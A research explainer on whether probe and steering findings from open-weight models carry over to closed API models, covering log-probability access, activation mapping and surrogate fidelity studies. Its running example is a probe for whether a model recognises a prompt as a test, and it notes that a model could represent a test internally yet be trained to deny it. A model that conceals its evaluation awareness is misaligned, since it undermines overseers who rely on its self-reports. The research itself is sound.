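# Transferring interpretability findings from open-weight to closed AI models through self-reports and behaviour

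## What can be measured in an open-weight model but not through an API?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the calculations that produce these probabilities. They examine which of the model's internal numbers carry a given piece of information, and whether changing those numbers changes the output. For this they need the model's parameters, the billions of fixed numbers that training produces. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, publish the parameters for download. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and receive text back.

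Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, that the models most in need of interpretation are the ones outsiders have the least access to. Academic groups therefore study small open models and hope that their findings generalise. Whether such a finding supports any claim about a closed model depends first on what researchers can measure with each kind of access.

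### Activations, probes and steering

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to every vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in current models it is usually thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model compares the activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record the activation at every token and every layer.

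A probe condenses an activation into one number for one property. The simplest kind is the difference-of-means probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes prompts that look like a safety test from prompts that look like ordinary use. She collects a set of each, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at one chosen layer, for instance at the last token. With activations of only two numbers, the arithmetic fits in a few lines:

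- Two test-like prompts give (4, 4) and (6, 2). Their mean is (5, 3).
- Two ordinary prompts give (1, 0) and (3, −2). Their mean is (2, −1).
- The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Division by that length gives the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8).
- A new prompt gives (4, 1). Its probe score is its projection onto the direction: 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2.

The two means score 5.4 and 0.4. With a threshold halfway between them, at 2.9, the new prompt would fall just on the test-like side.

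Researchers test a probe on prompts they did not use to build it and usually report its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three new test-like prompts score 5.1, 3.2 and 2.0, and three ordinary ones score 2.6, 1.1 and 0.4, the test-like prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC on a new data set even when nearly all the prompts fall on one side of the old threshold.

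Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show which property the probe detects. If all the test-like prompts were multiple-choice questions and none of the ordinary ones were, the probe's direction may track the format. The AUROC also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, since the score would be the same if no later layer used that direction.

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and the remaining layers process the altered vector. In the example, adding twice the direction moves (4, 1) to (5.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 3.2 to 5.2. The prompt has not changed, so a systematic change in the output must come from the addition. If the model starts to remark that it seems to be under evaluation, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction has a causal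 influence on what the model writes. A probe alone cannot show this. However, a large addition can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, and a direction for exam format might also elicit remarks about exams.

### Grades of access

Probes and steering both require activations. What remains without them depends on the provider.

| Access | What the researcher receives | Measures it permits | Examples |
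|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | All activations, the full probability distribution, the raw reasoning | Probes, steering, and everything below | Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss |
| Top-K log-probabilities | Text, with the log-probabilities of the K likeliest tokens at each position | Comparison of answer probabilities; statements and behaviour | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Text only | The answer | Statements and behaviour | Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off |
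| Text with hidden or summarised reasoning | The answer and at most a summary of the reasoning before it | Statements in the answer, and behaviour | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. Chlenski and colleagues show that the difference between two log-probabilities, the log-odds, equals a projection of the final-layer activation onto one fixed direction. An API that returns log-probabilities therefore gives researchers limited information about the model's internal activations, but it doesn't let them read the middle layers or steer the model's activations.

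Few leading closed models now return even log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because neither returned them. However, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did return some. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, requesting two or more alternatives per position caused a server error, although one user later got twenty from GPT-5.4. Comparing two answers requires the log-probabilities of both, so the chosen token's log-probability alone is a poor substitute.

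OpenAI currently restricts access to log-probabilities when a model reasons, that is, generates text before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning first. But GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so a researcher who turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities studies the model in a condition that many customers never use.

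Anthropic runs an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the interface drops most unsupported fields without an error message, and the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in Claude's responses as always empty. The evidence for Google is weaker because it comes from the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, described requests that had worked until that day and then failed. A study that depends on log-probabilities can thus become impossible to repeat from one day to the next.

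Providers also restrict the reasoning text. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models but offers a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models*. For the open-weight model gpt-oss, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for passing on the full text. Google's API returns only the final output by default, but developers can turn on summaries, according to the Japanese edition of its guide, *Gemini が考えています*.

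According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. The API can return a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it unless the developer asks for it. On several of these newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the API may also refuse a request that tries to get the model to include its internal reasoning in its answer. A researcher who asks one of these models about its own state may trigger such a refusal, and would have to count refusals separately from the model's denials.

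### What else a closed product conceals

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls missing numbers the information restriction problem and describes two other problems.

The credit assignment problem arises because a closed product is more than a language model. It may also include a system prompt (instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters, web search, stored facts about the user, or further models. Language models react strongly to small changes in a prompt, so a hidden instruction can shift results in ways that outsiders cannot trace. Other components can also intervene. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra has automated misalignment monitoring that runs alongside supported requests and can stop a conversation for review. So when a closed chatbot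 denies having noticed a test, the denial may come from the model's training, from a line in the system prompt, or from a filter that altered the reply.

An API model can change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. They add that providers have not always announced such changes, and that findings about a retired model can no longer be replicated. OpenAI's changelog lists milder cases from 2026. The company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new model in June, August and October. On September 25 it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an undated default snapshot for the company's flagship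 model, so users could not tell from the name alone if the model were replaced.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that some system did a certain thing at least once. They consider it sufficient "only in principle" for evaluating a model, comparing models, or explaining a model from its behaviour, because each of these requires fixes that providers do not currently supply. It is not sufficient at all for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internals. They add that even an open-weight model may not be sufficient, since undisclosed training data may overlap with the test.

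There is a case for relaxing this strict standard when the product itself is being studied. A regulator may care about the product as customers use it, filters included, and Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept closed products as objects of study when the question concerns effects on people or possible harms. Transferring a probe result is different, because the result concerns the activations of one fixed set of weights. To apply it to a closed product, a researcher has to attribute the product's output to the model inside. Recording the model name, date and settings, and repeating the measurement later, can expose some changes but cannot separate the model from the rest of the product.

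### From a report to a state

An outsider can still collect two kinds of evidence from a closed model, verbalised readouts and behavioural measures. A verbalised readout is text in which a model describes its own state. It is a self-report if it answers a question, such as "Do you think this is a test?", but it can also appear unprompted in the reasoning or the answer. A behavioural measure records what the model does, such as which of two options it chooses, whether it abstains from a question, or whether its answers differ between two contexts. Behaviour doesn't make a claim that can be true or false, as a readout does, so the researcher has to infer from the pattern of choices what state might explain it.

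A model's choices are visible at every level of access, but its unprompted remarks can be hidden along with its reasoning. In gpt-oss, a researcher can search the full reasoning text for mentions of testing. With Claude, she can see at best another model's summary of the reasoning, which may omit remarks that appeared in the original.

Self-reports are attractive because researchers can collect them from both open and closed models. Researchers run a set of prompts through open models and measure how closely the probe scores and self-reports correlate. They then put the same prompts and questions to a closed model and use its self-reports to infer what a probe would have shown. Suppose a probe measures whether a model represents a prompt as a test, and in several open models a high score regularly accompanies the answer "yes, this looks like a test". When a closed model gives the same answer,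 the researcher concludes that it also represents the prompt internally as a test.

The correlation alone does not justify the conclusion. The probe must measure the property it is named for rather than, say, the format of the prompts. The self-report must depend on the internal state, because a prompt that openly resembles an exam could independently raise the probe score and elicit the "yes". That dependence must also hold in the closed model, which was trained differently, and the text that the API returns must be that model's own. Researchers can test the first two conditions in open models, with new prompts and with steering. The provider could test the third directly because it has the weights. Outsiders have only indirect evidence for it, such as surrogate fidelity, the degree to which measurements on an open model predict the same measurements on the closed one.

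## Why might a probe result from an open model fail to hold for a closed one?

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Llama that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones, and claims the result transfers to Claude. Her claim could mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the closed model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The same vector works | The vector from the open model separates new prompts when applied to the closed model's activations |
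| A linear representation of the property exists | Some direction fitted to the closed model's own activations separates new prompts, including prompts in unfamiliar formats |
| The representation plays the same causal role | Adding the direction to the closed model's activations changes the output as it does in the open model, and a random vector of the same length does not |
| The representation relates to the model's statements in the same way | Probe scores and self-reports from the closed model show the same coupling on the same prompts, and steering shifts the self-reports |

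If Llama's vector worked in Claude, Claude would have a linear representation of the property. But Claude could also have one along a different direction, or one that no later layer uses. A representation could also influence how carefully Claude answers a maths question without affecting what it writes when a user asks whether this is a test.

Every row of the table requires activations from Claude, which outsiders can't access, so they have to argue by analogy that a result found in Llama, Qwen and Gemma may also hold in Claude. This argument is stronger if results reliably carry over between open models, where researchers can check.

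### Why a copied vector fails

The toy probe for test-like prompts came from model A and had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose model B arranges the same prompts in the same way, but rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that an activation of (x, y) in A corresponds to (−y, x) in B.

| Prompt | Activation in A | A's probe in A | Activation in B | A's probe in B | Rotated probe in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
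| Test-like | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (−4, 4) | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Test-like | (6, 2) | 5.2 | (−2, 6) | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | (3, −2) | 0.2 | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 0.2 |

In model B, A's probe scores the two test-like prompts 0.8 and 3.6, and it gives the two ordinary prompts the same two scores. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, although B contains all the information that A does. Rotating the probe by the same quarter-turn, to (−0.8, 0.6), restores every prompt's original score.

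Two real models would share their axes only by chance, because training starts from random parameters and rewards only the output. In most current architectures, an engineer could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the parameters to match without changing the text it produces. Activations in different models also often have different numbers of entries, in which case a vector copied from one model can't be applied directly to the other.

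To find the rotation, the researcher runs the same texts through A and B, records a pair of activations for each text, and uses regression to fit a matrix that predicts B's activations from A's. In the toy example one pair would be enough, provided she already knew that the models differed by a rotation about the origin. Real activations have thousands of entries, so fitting the matrix takes far more data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used 12,800 neutral texts for each pair of models. The provider of a closed model withholds that model's activations, and log-probabilities cannot replace them.

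### Different rules for probes and steering directions

Even with activations from both models, the researcher must map a probe differently from a steering direction. A steering direction is a shift. If A's activation moves by some amount, the matrix that converts A's activations into B's also converts the shift:

steering direction in B = M(A→B) × steering direction in A

A probe is a way of computing a score. To apply A's probe to an activation from B, the researcher first converts that activation back into A's coordinates and then takes the projection. Doing both steps at once amounts to using a new vector in B:

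probe in B = transpose of M(B→A) × probe in A

Here M(B→A) is the matrix for the reverse conversion, which Sadeghi and Becker fit separately. Both conversions can include a constant offset. The offset cancels out of a shift and adds the same amount to every probe score, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

The steering rule and the probe rule give the same vector when the map from A to B is a pure rotation, but not when it is a stretch. Suppose B doubles the first number of every activation in A. The steering rule then turns the vector (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.8), while the probe rule turns it into (0.3, 0.8). In A, an ordinary prompt at (5, 0) scores 3 and a test-like prompt at (3, 4) scores 5. In B, these prompts lie at (10, 0) and (6, 4). The probe rule's vector still gives them scores of 3 and 5, but the steering rule's vector gives 12 and 10.4, which ranks the ordinary prompt above the test-like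 one.

The choice of rule matters in real models too. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes from Llama and Qwen to Gemma with the probe rule, the probes achieved 86–91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe. With the steering rule, they achieved between −10% and 17%. Steering directions transferred from Gemma to Llama and Qwen had 62–81% of the normal effect with the steering rule, but almost no effect with the probe rule.

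### How well directions carry over between open models

Mapping works best between closely related models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a small and a larger model within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. To test the maps, they ran a text through the first part of one model, converted the activations, and ran them through the rest of the other model. When they went from the smaller model to the larger one, the prediction error was 11% above the larger model's own error for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma-2. The maps therefore preserve much of the information the second model uses, but lose a noticeable part of it.

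Despite this loss, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied through the map was about as accurate, averaged over eight classification tasks, as a probe trained directly on the larger one. Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma-2 answer in a particular language and mapped them between the two sizes. The mapped direction worked about as well as the native one for some languages and hardly at all for others. Directions for more frequent languages tended to transfer better.

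Sadeghi and Becker took on a harder problem, because their three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, come from different families. They built directions for truthfulness from true and false answers to questions, and for sentiment from positive and negative reviews. Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models make twelve comparisons.

- Mapped probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5. If the target's own probe scores 0.96, a mapped probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.89.
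- Mapped steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own direction, at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.
- The probe kept more than the steering direction in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

A map restricted to rotations and reflections transferred probes about as well as the unrestricted map in ten of the twelve comparisons. So for these probes, much of the difference between the models resembles the rotation in the toy example.

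The gap between probes and steering is less certain than it looks from the count of eleven. AUROC can't rise above 1, so near the top of the scale, a large loss of separation between the two classes lowers it only slightly. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that separation in standard deviations instead, the mapped probes kept only 65–79% of it and led in nine of the twelve comparisons. The maps also fitted the test texts worse than the neutral texts, which may account for part of the steering loss. The twelve comparisons all reuse the same three models, so they are not independent.

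Even within a single model, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that its direction affects the model's behaviour. The directions that best detected truthfulness steered it only 21–64% as strongly as the difference between the class means did. In Gemma, the difference between the means barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet adding it changed the model's answers. Showing that a probe also works in a second model therefore doesn't show that its direction has the same causal role there.

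### Do models converge on the same representations?

None of these studies could include a closed model. A more general argument would be that all capable models develop similar representations, whoever trains them. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if their objectives, data and modalities differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

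Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence for this hypothesis is much weaker than the claim. The evidence comes from neighbour overlap. For each captioned picture, researchers list the k pictures nearest to it in a vision model and the k captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then count how many of the listed captions belong to the listed pictures. Huh and colleagues studied how this overlap grows with capability.

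*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) makes the main critique, showing that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Longer activation vectors raise the chance level of measures that compare all inputs at once. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so the best match among them scores higher by chance. Neighbour overlap is less affected by vector length, because its chance level is k/(n−1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs.

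To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, recomputed the scores many times, and rescaled the real score against the shuffled ones. After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between inputs did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only local neighbourhoods converge.

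Shi and colleagues dispute that correction, arguing that it can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the global trend with language model size kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a different distinction, between relations among inputs and the distances between them. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds that relations also converge globally, as measured by the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. But they calculate that about 88% of the links two models share only join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little information beyond neighbour overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical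 grounds that similarity scores may partly reflect spurious correlations and that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about.

Even full convergence between two models would not guarantee that a probe transfers, so this dispute matters less for probe transfer than it may seem. In the rotation example, all distances between prompts are identical in the two models, which is as much convergence as anyone has claimed, yet A's probe performs at chance in B. Full convergence would support the claim that a linear representation exists in the closed model, but the researcher would still need a map between the two models' representations to find it.

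Even if two models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours, a property that a linear probe can detect in one may not be linearly detectable in the other. If a straight row of points is wound into a loose spiral, each point keeps its nearest neighbours, but a straight line can no longer separate the first half of the row from the second. Similarity averaged over thousands of captions is also weak evidence about any particular property, such as whether a prompt looks like a test.

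### Training, scale and architecture

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for when a finding about one model extends to another. He proposes that researchers state in which respect they expect it to extend:

- function: some component in each model does the same job;
- development: the component appears at a similar point in training;
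- position: it sits at a similar depth;
- relations: it interacts with other components in the same way;
- configuration: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that focus on the token immediately before the current one. He compared nine training runs with different random starting points for each of four Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at very similar times, after about two billion tokens of training, but their position varied considerably more, even though all the runs used the same data. In larger models the heads appeared earlier and focused more strongly on the preceding token.

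Copying a vector from one model to another requires the models to match in configuration, the most specific of the five kinds of match, and usually in position too. A closed model differs from an open one in data, size and architecture, and outsiders usually don't know by how much.

A linear map from a smaller model can reach only part of a larger model's space, and closed flagship models are probably larger than most of the open models that academics study. Chen and colleagues found that directions for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between two GPT-2 models, while directions for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, a single "this is a test" direction in a small model could correspond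 to several in a large one, such as separate directions for exams, safety evaluations and staged hacking exercises.

Architecture also affects how hard to push a model's activations. In the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of an activation was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They scaled each push to the activation's length, but still had to use a tenth of the relative strength in Gemma because the strength used for the other two models caused about a hundred times as much disturbance in it.

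Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, is probably the greatest threat to claims about self-reports. It can change a probe's direction, as researchers have observed across the training stages of the open Olmo models, and it also shapes how a model talks about itself. Two models could have the same internal representation of a test, with one trained to mention it and the other to deny it. The mapping studies offer little evidence on this. Chen and colleagues trained their maps on general internet text and left chat-formatted text for future work, while Sadeghi and Becker used chat models without the chat format. Attributions, which estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced an answer, aren't an easy substitute for probes because they agree poorly between models.

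### By-products of the probe's texts

A probe may also fail to transfer because it never measured the intended property. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. If a probe meant to detect test-like prompts actually tracks multiple-choice format, it will fail on a closed model's free-form conversations, however similar the two models are.

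Successful transfer doesn't rule this problem out. Almost any language model represents whether a text is multiple-choice, so a probe that tracks the format should transfer very well if the researcher tests it on the same kind of prompts. Sadeghi and Becker built and tested their truthfulness directions on a single data set, and cite earlier work in which such probes generalised poorly to others. When they removed an instruction from the prompt and changed a separator, the effect of Gemma's main steering direction on truthfulness fell by about two thirds. Researchers therefore need to test a transferred probe on new formats and topics in the target model, as well as on new examples.

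### A study that combines closed behaviour with open activations

These problems occur together in *When Models Examine Themselves*, a study by the independent researcher Dadfar (2026). He examined whether the words models use to describe their own processing track anything measurable inside them. He first studied behaviour in three closed models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. He prompted them for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when the model processes the question "what are you?", followed by one final word.

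Across 145 runs, the models often used the same terms, such as "shimmer", "pulse" and "loop". Their final words depended heavily on the prompt. After a neutral prompt, all 34 final words were about experience, such as "wondering". After a prompt that described the model as mere pattern-matching, 91% of the 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process".

Dadfar measured activations in open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dadfar took the difference between the mean activations at the word "glint" when the model described itself and when it described light on a lake. The resulting direction separated 20 new prompts about the model's own processing from 20 others, except for one about computer processors. That prompt scored high because the word "processing" occurred so often, so the direction partly tracks vocabulary. Steering with a direction of this kind in Llama 70B moderately increased the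 density of introspective words.

Dadfar's central conclusion is that the link between a model's statements and its internal state is specific to self-description. In 50 runs of Llama 70B, the number of "loop" words correlated at 0.44 with how closely the size of each activation followed that of the one before. In 25 texts about roller coasters, knitting and similar topics, the correlation was 0.05. The evidence in Llama is weaker than it looks, because a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. The word "pull", which the prompt used for each numbered observation, also correlated at 0.40, nearly as strongly as "loop". The contrast was clearer in Qwen 2.5, where the correlation between the word "mirror" and slow oscillations in activation size was 0.62 in self-description and −0.09 in other texts, but Dadfar did no steering on that model.

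Llama and Qwen thus agreed only on the general pattern. Different words tracked different internal measures in the two models, and the layer Dadfar called the "hotspot" for introspection lay at 6% of the depth in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Even if Claude follows the same general pattern, nobody could infer from these two models what is happening inside Claude when it writes "shimmer".

Prompts complicate the inference further because changing the prompt alone can shift the relation between state and report, even within one model. In Llama 70B, switching between the neutral and the dismissive prompt changed the introspective vocabulary about twice as much as steering did. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, found a related effect in three open models. He intervened on their activations, asked for reports about emotion-like states, and varied the example answers in the prompt.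 When the examples came from a different intervention, the reports shifted towards the answers in those examples.

Dadfar acknowledges that he "cannot directly verify" that the mechanisms in Llama and Qwen produce the behaviour he saw in Claude and GPT. He takes the closed models' shared vocabulary as support, because different training data should lead to different words. But their training data probably overlap heavily, and any model trained on enough text about minds and machines may produce the same metaphors when asked to invent words for inner processes. Dadfar writes that researchers would need the closed models' activations to settle the matter, through either released weights or an API that returns them.

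## How can an open stand-in be tested against a closed model?

Outsiders can compare anything that a surrogate and the closed model it stands in for both return, but they cannot compare the two models' activations. Log-probabilities are the most useful outputs to compare because they have a known mathematical relation to an activation.

### From two log-probabilities to a projection

Let z be the activation at the last token, after the final layer and the rescaling that follows it. The model's raw score for a token is the dot product of z with that token's stored vector, u. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum, Z. In logarithms:

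log P(token) = z · u(token) − log Z

The term log Z depends on the whole vocabulary, but it is the same for every token. It therefore cancels when a researcher subtracts one log-probability from another:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u(true) − u(false))

Suppose z is (2, 1), the vector for "true" is (1, 0.5), the vector for "false" is (0, 1), and the only other token has the vector (0.5, 0). The raw scores are 2.5, 1 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. An API customer sees the log-probabilities −0.37 for "true" and −1.87 for "false". Their difference is 1.5, which equals the dot product of z with the direction (1, −0.5), although the customer can see neither vector.

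The log-odds therefore work like a probe score scaled by the length of the direction vector. But the direction comes from the model's parameters, so researchers can't choose it to suit the property they want to study. Chlenski and colleagues found that the stored vectors for "true" and "false" are quite similar in open models, and inferred that the difference between them captures only a small fraction of what the last layer represents.

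In practice, the equation holds only approximately. A model may write "true", "True" or "TRUE", so Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, which makes the relation slightly non-linear. The hosted models also returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When one answer has nearly all the probability, the other can be missing from that list, which leaves the log-odds unknown.

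### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of surrogate fidelity. For questions with two possible answers, each kind is a squared correlation between two sets of measurements, ranging from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation).

| Fidelity | What the researcher compares | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Both models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities from both |
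| Attribution | The change in both models' log-odds when she deletes part of the prompt | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic | An internal measurement, such as attention, in both models | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | An internal measurement in the surrogate with the target's attributions | Internals of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

Attribution relies on leave-one-out ablation. The researcher records the log-odds for the full prompt, deletes one sentence, runs the model again, and subtracts the new log-odds from the old. Then she restores the sentence and deletes the next. Take a passage about a bridge and the question "Can you walk across it?":

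| Prompt | Surrogate: log-odds | Surrogate: attribution | Target: log-odds | Target: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 3.0 | | 4.0 | |
| Without "It opened in 1932." | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Without "Residents cross it daily to reach the shops." | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Without "There is a footpath on the east side." | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Both models answer "true" with confidence, but the surrogate relies on the footpath, while the target relies on the residents. The squared correlation between the two columns of attributions is only 0.06. In the study, Chlenski and colleagues pooled the segments of all prompts and computed a single squared correlation.

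With an open model, a researcher can also split each attribution into the size and direction of the shift in z. In the earlier example, a shift of (2, 4) is large but leaves the log-odds unchanged, since 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. A shift of (1, −0.5) is a quarter as long but changes them by 1.25. A deletion could therefore shift z equally far in two models and still change their answers differently.

### Results for eleven models

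Chlenski and colleagues ran four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B themselves and used APIs to query six more models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. They counted the larger Llamas as closed, although Meta publishes the weights. These Llamas are the targets in half of the study's 30 open–closed pairs.

The main test set was BoolQ, which has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The others were ANLI (whether a statement follows from a text), WinoGrande (which of two words fits a gap) and RACE (reading exam questions with four options). All models had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows medians over pairs of models for three of the four benchmarks. The RACE column uses a measure that extends the squared correlation to several answers, so its absolute values are not comparable with those in the other columns.

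| Measurement | BoolQ, sentences | BoolQ, single words | WinoGrande | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 | 0.791 |
| Attribution fidelity | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| Agreement on average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Agreement on the size of the shift | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| Agreement on the direction of the shift | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
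| Surrogate's average attention against another model's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the prompt. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. For the open–closed pairs on BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404, both somewhat lower than for all pairs. The models agreed less about smaller parts of the prompt, so a surrogate that identifies the right sentence may still be wrong about which word in it matters.

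Attention weights determine how much each token's vector draws on each earlier token. They were very similar across the open models but explained almost none of the variation in attributions. On this evidence, similar attention patterns are not a reliable sign that two models work the same way, though researchers sometimes treat them as one. Attention did carry some information about how much a segment mattered, regardless of which answer it favoured. For sentences in the passage, average attention explained 12–14% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, while the size of the surrogate's own activation shift explained 42.5%.

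Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access-validity inversion, because the measurements that required full access were stable across models but predicted the causal effects poorly. The contrast between size and direction is less sharp than the table suggests, because deleting part of the system prompt moves every model's activations a long way, regardless of the passage's content. When they looked only at passage sentences, agreement on size fell to 0.599 and agreement on direction to 0.137. The same pairs of models still had an attribution fidelity of 0.394, so poor agreement on direction doesn't by itself prevent agreement on attributions.

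They also replaced the system prompt instead of deleting text. Ten alternative system prompts raised the average agreement on ANLI answers from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts that a new system prompt caused in one model's log-odds on particular questions hardly predicted the shifts in another model (0.092). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on their answers at about 0.84, but on the shifts at no more than 0.095.

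### Noise and shared answers

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 is hard to interpret without values for chance and perfect agreement. To estimate chance agreement, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments that matched in role, position in the prompt, correct answer, and both models' answers. Agreement after shuffling was 0.175, almost all of it from the question, since deleting the question makes any model less sure of its answer. On passage sentences, the shuffled agreement was only 0.017, compared with a real value of 0.404, so the models do share some sensitivity to what the sentences say.

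The upper bound comes from running every model five times. The open models gave identical results, while the attributions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 correlated with their own repeats at 0.953 and 0.958. Multiplying these gives 0.913, the highest fidelity this pair could reach and the lowest limit of any pair. Correcting for noise raised the median fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455, so nearly all of the shortfall is real disagreement between models.

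The repeated runs also showed that the hosted models had changed. Gemini gave the same output in all five runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. A surrogate's passing result therefore applies only to the version of the target it was tested against.

Prediction fidelity has a different weakness, which is that it can be high just because both models separate true statements from false ones. Suppose two models answer four questions whose correct answer is "true". Model A's log-odds are 4, 4, 6 and 6, and model B's are 4, 6, 4 and 6. The squared correlation is 0, so A's confidence doesn't help predict B's. If we add four questions whose correct answer is "false", with the same numbers negated, the correlation within each group is still 0, but the squared correlation over all eight questions is 0.92.

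The same effect appears in the real data when Chlenski and colleagues split BoolQ by correct answer:

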